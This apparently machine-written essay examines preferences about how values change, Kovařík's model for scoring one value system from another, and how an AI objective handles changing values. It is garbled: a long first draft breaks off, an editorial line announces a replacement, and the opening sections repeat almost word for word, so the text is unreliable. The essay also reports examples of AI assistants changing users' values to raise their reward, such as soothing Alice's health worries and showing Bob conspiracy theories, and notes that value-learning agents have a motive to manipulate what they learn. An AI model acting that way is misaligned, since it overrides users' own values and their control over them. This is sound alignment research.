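# Preferences about how values change, and how to write them into an AI's objective

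## What it means to have preferences about values, and why an AI's objective must take a stand on them

Preferences about values are preferences about what someone cares about, rather than about a good, an event or an act. They are common. A man who eats meat may wish that animals mattered more to him. A mother may hope that her children will come to prize honesty as she does. A voter may have no firm view of what her country should believe in fifty years but still object to anyone deliberately shaping those beliefs. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, have a practical reason to distinguish these preferences. An AI that people consult every day can change what they value while it helps them, and its designers must either decide how its objective should treat such changes or leave that undecided.

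### Three kinds of preference about values

A value system is everything a person uses to judge outcomes and acts as better or worse. Kovařík (2020), in *Values Form a Shifting Landscape*, uses the term just as broadly, to include all of an entity's preferences (whether stated or revealed by its choices), its decision rules, and anything else it uses to make decisions.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, sort what people want into four layers: momentary wants, goals that serve as means, lasting commitments and identities, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. The layers can conflict, and people have preferences about which should prevail. A smoker who wants a cigarette may also want to be rid of the craving. This second want is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences or values to have. Kanwal and Tran place meta-preferences in the layer of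 lasting commitments.

People's values change whether or not they have preferences about how they should. Kanwal and Tran gather evidence that early economic security shaped what whole generations value, and that after making a choice, people often rate the option they took more highly and the one they rejected less highly. So a person with a meta-preference has a view about which changes should happen, and how.

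An own-change preference is a wish for one's own values to change in some respect. The meat-eater who wants to care about animals has one. Giving up meat by willpower would not satisfy it, because his values would stay the same.

A convergence preference is a wish that other people's values move toward a target. The mother's target is her present values, but she might instead choose her reflective values, the ones she would hold after some specified process of learning and thinking. Either way, her preference is external, meaning that it is about other people's lives, goods or values rather than her own. Outward conformity does not satisfy it. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) discusses the Scandinavian switch in the 1970s from the formal to the informal word for "you". Some speakers may have switched only because they could no longer talk naturally otherwise,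 and still valued formality. Their switch would not satisfy someone who wanted her neighbours to value equality, because their values had not changed.

A non-steering preference is a wish for values to change, or stay the same, without anyone, and in particular any AI, directing them toward a chosen result. The voter can hold this preference and still welcome changes that come from argument, experience or a new technology. Few people reject all deliberate shaping of values. Kanwal and Tran point to moral education and public health work against smoking, where institutions treat shaping what people want as part of their job. Someone with a non-steering preference therefore has to specify whose steering they reject, since they can reject an AI's while accepting a teacher's.

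### Judging one value system from the standpoint of another

Kovařík pictures all possible value systems as points in a space, with similar ones close together. A person at one point has an opinion of all the others, and the model puts a number on each opinion. An imaginary button gives the numbers their meaning. If she had to choose which of two value systems to adopt and keep, she would press for the one with the higher number. The whole model is then one function,

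f: V × V → ℝ,

where V is the set of value systems and ℝ the real numbers. Write f(a, b) for the number that a person with values a gives to having values b. As her own values move, her scores for all the others move too, which is why Kovařík speaks of a shifting landscape.

In the model, a person can rank other values above their own. The meat-eater, for example, rates a more caring value system above his own, f(a, b) > f(a, a), but may lack the means to adopt it.

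When a person's values change from a to b, she may have wanted the change beforehand, f(a, b) > f(a, a), and she may be glad of it afterwards, f(b, b) > f(b, a). Kovařík's character Leela eats meat, would prefer a vegan's values, and endorses the change once she has made it. Morty starts with the same wish but regrets the change. The reverse can also happen. The essay *Choosing for Changing Selves I* describes someone who values staying child-free above being a parent, adopts a child, and may then rank the two in the opposite order. Whether the adoption went well depends on the evaluating standpoint, meaning whose values, and from what time, are used to score the outcome. Leela's change is an improvement from either standpoint, but the answer differs for Morty and may differ for the parent, so someone has to choose which standpoint to use.

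Value drift is gradual change in values that no one chose and that people who held the earlier values might not endorse. In Kovařík's terms, a person is indifferent to each step, so f(v₀, v₁) is about equal to f(v₀, v₀), f(v₁, v₂) is about equal to f(v₁, v₁), and so on. But f(v₀, vₙ) may be far below f(v₀, v₀), which means that the final values are much worse when judged by her original ones. Asking for her consent at each step would not detect the drift, because she would consent every time.

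A stable point is a value system whose holder sees every small change as a loss, so that f(s, v) < f(s, s) for every other v near s. Kovařík calls such a point an attractor if the values in a wider region all tend toward it. Stability differs from value lock-in, in which entrenched present values rule out later change or make it very unlikely. A person at a stable point stays because she sees nothing better nearby, whereas a person under lock-in may see something better and be unable to reach it.

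Kovařík uses stable points to state competing hopes for the future. One could look for the stable point that scores highest by our present values, or disregard those values and look for the one rated highest by the people who would hold its values, or compromise between the two. The second option requires comparing ratings between people. The button only puts one person's options in order, so it can't be used to compare how highly she rates her own values with how highly a stranger rates his.

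The function suits own-change preferences well and the other kinds less well. Convergence preferences would need a separate set of numbers, recording how much a person wants others to hold each value system. A monk, for example, may rate his vows highest for himself without wanting everyone to take them. Non-steering preferences do not fit at all, because f takes only a starting point and an end point, and someone who objects to steering cares about how the change happens. Kovařík makes a similar concession, that the model can describe what brainwashing and the abolition of slavery have in common, but that explaining how they differ requires going beyond it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) deals with a practical version of this problem, in which people's moral judgments shift while an AI is learning from them. The AI should follow legitimate shifts, for instance when the later answers reflect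 better-formed preferences, but should perhaps ignore others. Telling them apart requires understanding what caused the shift.

### Moral progress as movement toward one's own values

The choice of standpoint also determines what counts as moral progress. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, separates two senses of the term, in which either other people's values move toward ours or the world moves toward what we value. He calls it "degeneration" when other people's values move away from ours. He thinks all three are happening at once. Slavery has receded, and almost anyone who knew the facts would agree that people who are no longer enslaved are better off. Over the same centuries, attachment to extended family and personal honour has weakened in ways that would horrify many of our ancestors, and Armstrong sees no reason to think that such ideals are improving rather than just changing.

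Values that merely drift away from ours seem to become different without becoming worse. The decomposition still holds despite this objection if "degeneration" means only distance from a chosen standpoint. Other accounts include more than distance. In Philip Kitcher's theory of moral progress, as Nickel describes it, persistent serious moral differences are themselves a lack of progress, so ideal change is essentially convergence. A designer who adopted that theory would give an AI a preference for convergence without asking anyone whether they shared it.

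The decomposition is useful for AI because its parts can change independently. Better conditions on farms bring the world closer to what an animal advocate values even if no farmer changes his mind. A persuasion campaign can change many people's minds without improving conditions on any farm for years.

### Why an objective cannot leave the matter out

An AI system's objective is the quantity that its designers build it to make as large as possible. In the standard form, a reward function R gives a number to each step of the AI's work, and the objective is the expected sum of those numbers,

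E[ Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1,

where sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is what the AI does, and H is the number of steps. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe how common training methods infer such a function from people's choices and comparisons. They object that the practice assumes preferences which are static, complete, and independent of context and of other people.

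The problem is the assumption that preferences are static. If they change, R must come from somebody's values at some time, and the formula doesn't specify whose or when. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Training rewarded the assistant for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health produces more satisfaction than endlessly encouraging good habits. So it soothes her, and she ends up eating badly and quite content, though the Alice who made the request might be horrified. The assistant changed her values because this raised its score, even though nobody told it to change them.

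In their second example of this mechanism, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. With his current values, Bob would score the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each further exposure at +100. If each step counts according to the values Bob has at that step, the total score for influencing him is positive from the third step on.

Scoring every later step by a person's initial values does not make an AI's objective neutral. It gives the AI a reason to maintain whatever those values favoured, even after she has changed her mind for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. If designers also penalise influence itself, they write in a version of the non-steering preference. I know of no setting of R that avoids the choice, because the scoring has to use some set of values, held at some time.

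### Why an objective cannot leave the matter out

The draft above broke off partway and contains a slip into the first person. The complete section below replaces it.

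## What it means to have preferences about values, and why an AI's objective must take a stand on them

Preferences about values concern what someone cares about, rather than goods, events or acts. They are common. A man who eats meat may wish that animals mattered more to him. A mother may hope that her children will come to value honesty as she does. A voter may have no firm view of what her country should believe in fifty years but still object to anyone engineering those beliefs. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, have a practical reason to distinguish between these kinds of preferences, because an AI that people consult every day can change what they value. Its designers must either decide how its objective counts such changes or leave that undecided.

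### Three kinds of preference about values

A value system is everything a person uses to judge outcomes and acts as better or worse. Kovařík (2020), in *Values Form a Shifting Landscape*, defines the term just as broadly, to include all of an entity's preferences (whether stated or revealed by its choices), its decision rules, and anything else it uses to make decisions.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts what people want into four layers: momentary wants, goals that serve as means to other ends, lasting commitments and identities, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. These layers can conflict. A smoker who wants a cigarette may also want to be rid of the craving. This second want is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences or values to have. The paper places meta-preferences in the layer of lasting commitments.

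People's values change whether or not they have preferences about those changes. Kanwal and Tran gather evidence of this from whole generations, whose early economic security shaped what they prize, and from single choices, after which people often rate the option they chose higher and the one they rejected lower. So a person with a meta-preference has a view about which changes should happen, and how.

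An own-change preference is a wish for one's own values to change in some way. The meat-eater, for example, wants to care about animals. Giving up meat by willpower alone would not satisfy this preference, because he still wouldn't care about them.

A convergence preference is a wish that other people's values move toward a target. The mother's target is her present values. She might instead prefer her reflective values, meaning those she would hold after some specified process of learning and thinking. Either way, she has an external preference, which is a preference about other people's lives, goods or values rather than her own. Outward conformity does not satisfy it. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) discusses the Scandinavian switch in the 1970s from the formal to the informal word for "you". Some speakers may have switched only because they could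 no longer talk naturally otherwise, and still valued formality. If someone wanted her neighbours to value equality, those speakers' switch would not satisfy her preference.

A non-steering preference is a wish that values change, or stay the same, without anyone, and in particular any AI, directing them toward a chosen result. The voter can still welcome changes that come from argument, experience or a new technology. Few people reject deliberate shaping altogether. Kanwal and Tran point to moral education and public health work against smoking, where institutions treat shaping what people want as part of their job. Someone with a non-steering preference therefore has to specify whose steering it excludes, and can exclude an AI's while accepting a teacher's.

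### Judging one value system from the standpoint of another

Kovařík pictures all possible value systems as points in a space, with similar ones close together. A person at one point has an opinion of all the others, and the model puts a number on each opinion. An imaginary button gives the numbers their meaning. If she had to choose which of two value systems to adopt and keep, she would press for the one with the higher number. The whole model is then one function,

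f: V × V → ℝ,

where V is the set of value systems and ℝ the real numbers. Write f(a, b) for the number that a person with values a gives to having values b. As her own values move, her scores for all the others move too, which is why Kovařík speaks of a shifting landscape.

In the model, a person can prefer other values to their own. The meat-eater, for example, gives a more caring value system a higher number than his own, f(a, b) > f(a, a), but he may lack the means to adopt it.

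When a person's values change from a to b, we can ask whether she wanted the change beforehand, f(a, b) > f(a, a), and whether she is glad of it afterwards, f(b, b) > f(b, a). Kovařík's character Leela eats meat, would prefer a vegan's values, and endorses the change once she has made it. Morty starts with the same wish but regrets the change. Someone can also be glad of a change they didn't want. The essay *Choosing for Changing Selves I* describes a person who prefers staying child-free to being a parent, adopts a child, and may then prefer being a parent. Whether the adoption went well depends on the evaluating standpoint, which specifies whose values, and from what time, we use to score the outcome. Leela's earlier and later values give the same answer, but Morty's differ and the parent's can too, so someone has to choose which standpoint to use.

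Value drift is gradual change in values that no one chose and that people who held the earlier values might not endorse. In Kovařík's terms, a person is indifferent to each step, so f(v₀, v₁) is about equal to f(v₀, v₀), f(v₁, v₂) is about equal to f(v₁, v₁), and so on, but f(v₀, vₙ) may be far below f(v₀, v₀). Asking for her consent at each step would not detect the drift, because she would have no reason to refuse.

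A stable point is a value system whose holder sees every small change as a loss, so that f(s, v) < f(s, s) for all v near s. Kovařík calls a stable point an attractor if all the values in a wider region tend toward it. Stability differs from value lock-in, in which entrenched present values rule out later change or make it very unlikely. A person at a stable point keeps her values because she sees nothing better nearby, whereas a person under lock-in may see better values but be unable to adopt them.

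Kovařík uses stable points to describe competing hopes for the future. One could look for the stable point that scores highest by our present values, disregard present values and look for the one whose holders rate it highest, or compromise between the two. The second approach requires comparing how highly different people rate their own values. The button doesn't allow this comparison because it only ranks one person's options.

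The function suits own-change preferences better than the other kinds. Convergence preferences would need a separate set of numbers recording how much a person wants others to hold each value system. A monk, for example, may rate his vows highest for himself without wanting everyone to take them. The function cannot represent non-steering preferences, because f takes only a starting point and an end point, and someone who objects to steering cares about how values get from one to the other. Kovařík makes a similar concession, that the model can describe what the abolition of slavery and brainwashing have in common but cannot by itself explain how they differ. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which deals with training AI on moral judgments that people revise over time, describes a practical case of the same problem. The AI should follow legitimate revisions, such as those that reflect better-formed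 preferences, and perhaps ignore others, but telling them apart requires understanding what caused the revision.

### Moral progress as movement toward one's own values

The choice of standpoint also determines what counts as moral progress. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes two kinds of progress, one in which other people's values move toward ours and one in which the world moves toward what we value. He calls it "degeneration" when other people's values move away from ours, and he thinks all three are happening at once. Slavery has receded, and almost anyone who knew the facts would agree that people who are no longer enslaved are better off. Over the same centuries, attachment to extended family and personal honour has weakened in ways that would horrify many of our ancestors, and Armstrong sees no reason to think that such ideals are improving rather than just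 changing.

One objection is that values that merely drift away from ours become different without becoming worse. This seems right, but the decomposition still holds if "degeneration" means only distance from a chosen standpoint. Other accounts involve stronger assumptions. In Philip Kitcher's theory of moral progress, as Nickel describes it, persistent serious moral differences are themselves a lack of progress, so ideal change is essentially convergence. A designer who adopted that theory would give an AI a preference for convergence without asking anyone whether they had that preference.

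An AI could pursue one part of Armstrong's decomposition without the other. Better conditions on farms bring the world closer to what an animal advocate values even if no farmer changes his mind, and a persuasion campaign can change many people's minds without improving conditions on any farm for years.

### Why an objective cannot leave the matter out

An AI system's objective is the quantity that its designers build it to make as large as possible. In the standard form, a reward function R gives a number to each step of the AI's work, and the objective is the expected sum of those numbers,

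E[ Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1,

where sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is what the AI does, and H is the number of steps. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe how common training methods infer such a function from people's choices and comparisons. They object that the practice assumes preferences which are static, complete, and independent of context and of other people.

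The problem here is the assumption that preferences are static. If they change, R must come from a particular person's values at a particular time, and the formula doesn't specify which person or what time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health produced more satisfaction than endlessly encouraging good habits. Alice therefore ends up eating badly and quite content, which might horrify the Alice who made the request. The assistant changed her values as a means to a higher score, though nobody told it to change them.

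Another of their examples illustrates the mechanism with numbers. An AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. With his current values, Bob would score the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he then scores each further exposure at +100. If each step is scored by the values Bob has at that step, the total score from influencing him is positive from the third step on.

An objective that scores every later step by a person's initial values is not neutral. It gives the AI reason to keep pursuing whatever those values favoured, even after she has changed her mind for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues call this result reward lock-in. If designers also penalise influence itself, they write a version of the non-steering preference into the objective.

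An AI may also hold values in place without any incentive to do so. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a running average M of its user's values V. At every step, its influence changes her values by α(M − V), where α is the strength of the pull toward her past values. With α at 0.1, a user who has moved from 0.2 to 0.3 while M is still 0.2 loses 0.01 of that move at the next step. The simulations suggest that value lock-in is a risk when α stays fixed while social conditions change. The pull is an assumption of the model, though, and only experiments can show how strong it is in real life.

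Experiments so far suggest that talking with AI models has some influence on people's values, but how deep it goes is uncertain. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 US adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, under instructions that named no values and forbade the model to recommend a decision. A control group read fixed AI-generated considerations instead. On a values questionnaire straight afterwards, those who had talked with a model gave more priority than the control group to personal interests relative to their relations with others, by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points (roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations). This gap had almost disappeared by the next task, which involved no AI. The result is therefore evidence about the priorities active during a decision, but only weak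 evidence about lasting values. The effects of deliberate persuasion seem to last longer. In an earlier experiment by Teng and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues describe, a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgments did so in five-minute chats, and the shift lasted for two weeks.

### Ten people and five actions

A small invented case lets us compare the alternatives. Ten people place themselves on a scale from 0 to 1 according to how much weight they think humans owe to animals' interests. Six are at 0.2 and four at 0.8. Ana is one of the four, but on reflection she would hold 0.6. If no one intervenes for ten years, the six drift to 0.3 and the four stay where they are. (Nickel calls it differential value change when groups in one society change in substantially different ways.) A single number is enough to show how objectives diverge, though it is a crude picture of a value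 system, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that some human values cannot be measured on a common scale at all.

An AI can leave everyone alone, help only Ana to reflect, persuade the other nine to 0.8, persuade them to 0.6, or freeze everyone's present values. Persuasion works completely, Ana stays at 0.8 unless the AI helps her reflect, and her reflection does not affect the others. The table gives distances after ten years, so lower is better. The baseline is the "unsteered path", the course people's values would take without the AI's influence.

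| Action | Nine others: mean distance from 0.8 | Nine others: mean distance from 0.6 | Nine others: mean distance from the unsteered path | Ana: distance from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alone | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Help only Ana reflect | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0 | 0 |
| Persuade the nine to 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.2 |
| Persuade the nine to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.2 |
| Freeze present values | 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.067 | 0.2 |

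The top left figure, for example, is the average distance from 0.8 across nine people. Six are at 0.3, which is 0.5 away, and three are at 0.8, so the average is (6 × 0.5 + 3 × 0) / 9 = 0.333.

If Ana wants her own values to become what she would hold on reflection, the AI should help her reflect. If she wants the others to share her values, it should persuade them to move to 0.8 for her present values or 0.6 for her reflective ones. If she doesn't want the others steered, it should leave them alone, and helping her reflect does equally well because the column covers only the nine others. Reflection moves Ana to 0.6, which is off her unsteered path, but whether the AI has steered her depends on how it helps.

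The second-best actions also matter, since a real AI may not have the best one available. If the target is 0.6, persuading people to the wrong target, 0.8, puts them 0.2 away, which is closer than the 0.267 that results from leaving them alone. An AI with either convergence objective would rather persuade people toward the other objective's target than not persuade them at all. Freezing everyone's values comes within 0.067 of the unsteered path only because that path is short, so measuring distance alone makes ending all change look nearly harmless.

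An AI can still have reason to change people's values when its objective leaves out all four columns. Suppose its only task is to choose one rule for the group's shared canteen, again a number from 0 to 1, and its score is the mean distance between the rule and what the ten people value after ten years, with lower being better. If it leaves everyone alone, the best rule is 0.3, which matches the six exactly and is 0.5 away from the other four, for a mean of 0.2. Helping Ana reflect lowers the mean to 0.18, and freezing everyone raises it to 0.24. Persuading the other nine to 0.6 lowers it to 0.02. Persuading them to 0.8 puts all ten people at 0.8, so a rule of 0.8 gives a mean of 0. The AI therefore picks the same action as one built to spread Ana's present values.

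## Finding out which of these preferences a person has

When people talk about how values should change, they rarely say enough for an AI to act on. Suppose Ana says, "I wish people took animals more seriously." She could want to change herself, spread her own view or get better laws, and the AI should act differently in each case. Five questions help to tell these wishes apart. Asking them outright often fails because the things she might want usually go together in her experience, so she will say she wants all of them. Each question therefore needs an imagined case in which she could get one of these things without the others.

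### Whose values should change?

Suppose the AI has time either to help Ana reflect or to talk to the six people who are now at 0.2. If she chooses her own reflection, she has an own-change preference, and the AI can skip to the last question, which is how the change comes about. If she chooses the talks with the six people, her preference is external. If she wants both, the AI should record two preferences, because it may later be able to satisfy only one.

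The word "people" also needs narrowing. A mother who hopes her children will value honesty may not mind what strangers value. Repeating the case with a sister, a colleague and someone in another country shows whose values the wish covers.

### Does the target move when her own values move?

Ana is at 0.8 today. If she has come to hold 0.5 in five years, should the AI then move the others toward 0.8 or 0.5? If she answers 0.8, her target is fixed at today's values, and if she answers 0.5, it follows her. A target that follows her differs from her reflective values because it changes whenever her values do, whatever the reason.

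*Models of preferences in distant situations* explains why neither answer is comfortable. A well-off person says that if she were poor, she would put saving before consumption. In fact, once poor, she would put consumption first. An AI that acted on her present judgement would hold her to a preference that she no longer had, and she might come to resent her past self for it. An AI that acted on the later judgement would be serving a preference that she does not have now and may never have. That preference would also depend on how she became poor, since medical bankruptcy might leave her with different priorities from a bad investment. (If she says that her personal accountant would advise her, the AI can ignore the answer, because she has misunderstood what being poor is like.)

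The AI may also affect which route she takes. In the running example, the six drift to 0.3 over ten years if no one steers, and the nine others are then an average of 0.333 away from Ana's 0.8. An AI with a following target could persuade Ana to move to 0.3 too. This would halve the average distance to (6 × 0 + 3 × 0.5) / 9 = 0.167, but Ana is unlikely to think she got what she wanted. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes the general problem. An agent that learns its values from people has to follow its current values while it learns its future ones, and the conflict between the two gives it a motive to manipulate what it learns. He presents an "indifferent" agent that lacks this motive.

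If Ana wants the AI's objective to change as her values change, the AI needs to ask her which changes should count. She might accept those that come from reading and argument but exclude any that the AI caused.

### Does she want agreement for itself or for its results?

One test is to ask Ana whether she would still want the others to move to 0.8 if the canteen's charter set the rule at 0.8 whatever the members thought. If she wouldn't, her wish was instrumental, and an AI could have satisfied it by getting the charter changed. Another is to ask whether she would still be pleased if everyone came to share her view but the rule stayed at 0.3 for good. If she would, she wants agreement at least partly for itself.

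An instrumental wish depends on the person's beliefs about the world, particularly whether she thinks that opinions affect policy. Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017), in *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, asked 208 online participants about four policies. On average, 87% thought that policy on marijuana and same-sex marriage responds to public opinion, but only 40% thought so of military spending and surveillance by the National Security Agency. Among participants who expected others to come round to their view, 96% expected policy to follow on the first two issues and 57% on the other two. A person who opposes surveillance may thus see little point in changing anyone's mind about it. An AI that recorded her as indifferent to what others value would be mistaking a belief about government for a preference, and the record would be wrong as soon as she thought that the government responded to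 public opinion.

### Does she want others to agree with her or to be right?

Ana thinks her view is correct, so she will ordinarily see no difference between others agreeing with her and others being right. A test case that separates the two has to be one where she is wrong. Suppose her view is 0.8, the right answer is 0.5, and no one will find this out without the AI's help. Would she rather the others held 0.8 or 0.5? If she says 0.5, persuading them to move to 0.8 would go against what she wants, and the AI should instead help everyone, including Ana, investigate the question. If she says 0.8, she wants others to agree with her current view.

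Some people will reject the question because they doubt that values can be right or wrong. The AI can then ask about a factual belief behind the value. For example, if someone cares about fish because she believes they feel pain, the AI can ask whether she would want others to keep sharing her concern if that belief turned out to be false.

People who consider their views objective are more likely to expect others to adopt them. Rogers and colleagues asked 277 people to write two or three sentences on why a sensible person might prefer a particular phone operating system. One group wrote about the system they preferred, and the other wrote about its rival. The first group rated the choice as more objective (50 against 40 on a 100-point scale), and 85% of them expected their preferred system to be the more popular one in five years, compared with 70% of the second group. In Harvard Kennedy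 School's *Paralysis through optimism*, Rogers says political partisans often seem to think others will eventually see how obviously correct they are. Someone who thinks this way may never have asked herself whether she would want others to agree with her even if she were wrong.

### Does it matter to her how the change happens?

The AI can ask Ana to compare two histories that both end with everyone at 0.8. In one, the others visited farms and argued among themselves for years. In the other, an AI sent each of them messages tailored to persuade that person. If Ana doesn't mind which one happened, she cares only about the end state. If she prefers the first, she has some non-steering preference, and the AI can find out how strong it is by asking again with the first history ending further from 0.8. In the running example, persuasion would close a gap of 0.333, so if she would still rather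 the AI left the others alone, avoiding persuasion matters more to her than closing that gap.

The AI should then repeat the comparison with an ending that Ana dislikes, such as everyone at 0.2, because people's judgements about whether a change is authentic depend partly on whether they approve of it. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, a draft replication report, describes the original finding by Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) that observers see a change as reflecting a person's true self when they consider the change morally good. The draft adds that observers' own moral and political values guide what they consider good. If Ana objects to AI messages that lead people to 0.2 but welcomes the same messages when they lead to 0.8, she objects to the result and has no non-steering preference. If she objects both times, the AI still has to find out whose steering she rejects,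 perhaps by replacing itself in the story with a teacher or an advertising campaign.

### How asking can change the answer

Many people will never have thought about cases like these, so a question may create a preference where there was none. Armstrong worries that the longer a questioner talks with someone, the more extreme the preferences it can create. Even a short exercise may be enough to influence someone. In the phone experiment, participants wrote only a few sentences, and the two groups' forecasts differed by 15 percentage points. Those were forecasts rather than wishes, but a newly formed wish may well be as easy to change.

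The risk is greater when an AI both asks the questions and acts on the answers, because it has a reason to find preferences that are easy to satisfy. Ana's non-steering preference, for example, makes the AI's work harder, and a few leading questions about how much animals suffer might persuade her to drop it.

Telling a person which preferences she has can also change them. *Models of preferences in distant situations* mentions that people may rebel against the preferences an AI has determined they have. If an AI tells someone that she wants everyone to agree with her, she may object to the description and sincerely deny it from then on.

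### One-step hypotheticals

Armstrong's response is to rely on one-step hypotheticals, which he sets out in *One-step hypothetical preferences*. A one-step hypothetical is any short event that would make a person consider something and judge it, such as a friend asking her a question or her noticing something on a television in the background. She doesn't have to answer aloud, because her judgement is what matters. Armstrong compares such preferences to a translator's knowledge, which the translator can't list on request but can use when given a sentence to translate.

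The idea can be written as a function. Let I be the set of short events that could happen to Ana this week, each imagined as the first such event of the week. Then

F(i) = (M, J),

where i is one of these events, M is the mental model that it would lead her to use, and J is the judgement that she would make within that model. For two situations A and B, J(A, B) is positive if she prefers A and negative if she prefers B. Its size is the strength of the preference, and J(A, B) = −J(B, A). J has no value for situations that she is not comparing. No event in I comes after another, so her reaction to one can't affect her reaction to the next.

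No one could observe F in full, since Ana has only one week and it can begin in only one way, so the AI has to estimate F from the evidence it has. Armstrong wants the events and the period to be short, so that the AI reflects her values and has little chance to change them. But he allows questions about matters that are new to her, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a living tribe. These questions are meant to find out what she would think on first meeting the problem, not what she would think if she were wiser.

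A person's answers will often conflict. Ana might say yes to "Should your neighbours come to see animals as you do?" and no to "Should an AI change how your neighbours see animals?" Armstrong expects more contradictions on novel questions than on ordinary ones, but he thinks their pattern is informative. Ana's answers suggest that she wants her neighbours' views to converge with hers but objects to an AI steering them that way.

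In a comment on the proposal, Avturchin objected that a question may force a person to make a choice, which they then stick to for consistency. Someone could answer the Neanderthal question at random and later find reasons for the answer. Armstrong replied that later rationalising is irrelevant because no one will carry out all these interventions. His reply defends the definition, but an AI that estimates F by talking to people does carry out some of the interventions.

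Armstrong (2019) recognises this practical limit in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, where he imagines a person putting a price on a small violin. In theory, an AI could consider how she would answer at many times and in many phrasings. Her prices would average about 5.5, but they would vary with the time of day and with whether the description included the (accurate) word "handmade". In practice, he thinks, the AI could ask one question or perhaps two before her attitude to the violin changed and spoiled any further data. He suggests also using patterns from her other choices. If "handmade" affects how she values many objects, the AI can allow for that even when it has only one price for the violin. But few people make many choices about what society should value, so the AI would have less to learn from in Ana's case.

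In a comment on the violin example, tailcalled asked why the later answers should count as spoiled, when people's opinions usually improve with more thought. This seems to be the main weakness of the approach for preferences about values. Ana may first say that everyone should agree with her, and realize that she cares more about truth only when she considers the case in which she is wrong. Taking her first answer would mean ignoring what she learned. But her second answer is better only if the case helped her think rather than pushed her toward an answer, and a single conversation can't show which it did. With many people, researchers can randomize the order of the questions and check whether it affects the answers. Rogers and colleagues varied the order of most of their questions in a study of familiar topics such as abortion and soft drinks, and found no effect. There is less reason to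 expect this stability on new topics.

Armstrong would also give less weight to answers about extreme situations, because familiar concepts stop working there. For example, it is unclear whether a conscious plant would still be a plant in the usual sense. *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* warns that our preferences can become nonsensical in such cases. A person may still be completely certain of her answer, so the designer would be choosing for her to give it less weight. This is awkward for preferences about how values change. An AI that can change what a whole society values is far from anyone's ordinary experience, so the rule would discount people's answers about the cases where their preferences matter most.

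Following targets are also hard to fit into Armstrong's method. "Move people toward whatever I come to value" is a conditional preference, and its condition takes years to resolve. Armstrong accepts conditional preferences only when a short stream of information that is unlikely to manipulate the person can meet the condition. Under this rule, a short question can reveal that Ana wants the target to follow her, but it can't settle where the target will be. The next section covers how much her preferences about values should count against her other preferences.

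### What people expect and what they want

Psychologists have measured how people expect values to change more thoroughly than how they want them to change. In their first study, Rogers and colleagues asked 254 Americans to give their own views on nine topics and to forecast other people's views. On every topic, most participants expected opinion to move toward their own view. The share who did ranged from 64% for being a basketball fan to 91% for views of President Trump. There were two possible answers, so random guessing would give 50%.

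These percentages overstate the effect when opinion is moving in one direction. On abortion, 91% of participants who wanted easier access expected more people to want it in future. But so did 47% of those who wanted access to be harder, so only about half of that group expected opinion to move towards their own view. The gap between 91% and 47% is a better measure than the overall figure of 81%, because it compares two groups forecasting the same future.

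A second study, with 602 participants, compared forecasts with beliefs about the present. Trump's supporters thought 49% of the sample currently supported him and 57% would in a year. His opponents put current support at 37% and expected it to fall to 29%. The reported test statistics imply that the two groups' estimates differed by about 0.7 standard deviations for present support and about 1.6 for future support. In a third study, of 824 people in four countries, 62% expected most of their compatriots to share their political ideology in 20 years, compared with about 33% by chance. The share ranged from 73% in Japan to 45% in the Netherlands, where the result was not statistically significant.

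None of this shows that people want others to agree with them. The same pattern appeared for soft drinks, where 75% expected their favourite cola to gain on its rival, and few people can care much whether strangers share their taste in cola. Another possible explanation is that people presume things will improve when they know little about them, as *The Improvement Default* (Hillman, Antoun and Hauser, 2023) found in five studies. Someone who thinks her own values are better than other people's would then expect society to move toward them, whatever she wanted. Rogers and colleagues did find that scores on a general optimism scale did not predict how much money participants expected to make from changes in Trump's support, but a person can presume the world will improve without being optimistic by temperament.

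Expecting agreement may even make people do less to bring it about. Rogers and colleagues sent fundraising emails to 660,542 addresses on a Democratic mailing list. Half the emails said that the party's candidate for governor of Florida was ahead in a poll, and half said that he was behind. The emails reporting a lead brought 145 donations and the others brought 196, so news of a lead reduced donations by about a quarter, although fewer than one recipient in a thousand gave anything in either group. The emails changed beliefs about an election rather than about values. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about inferring preferences from effort, because a person who does nothing to spread her values may think that they will spread anyway.

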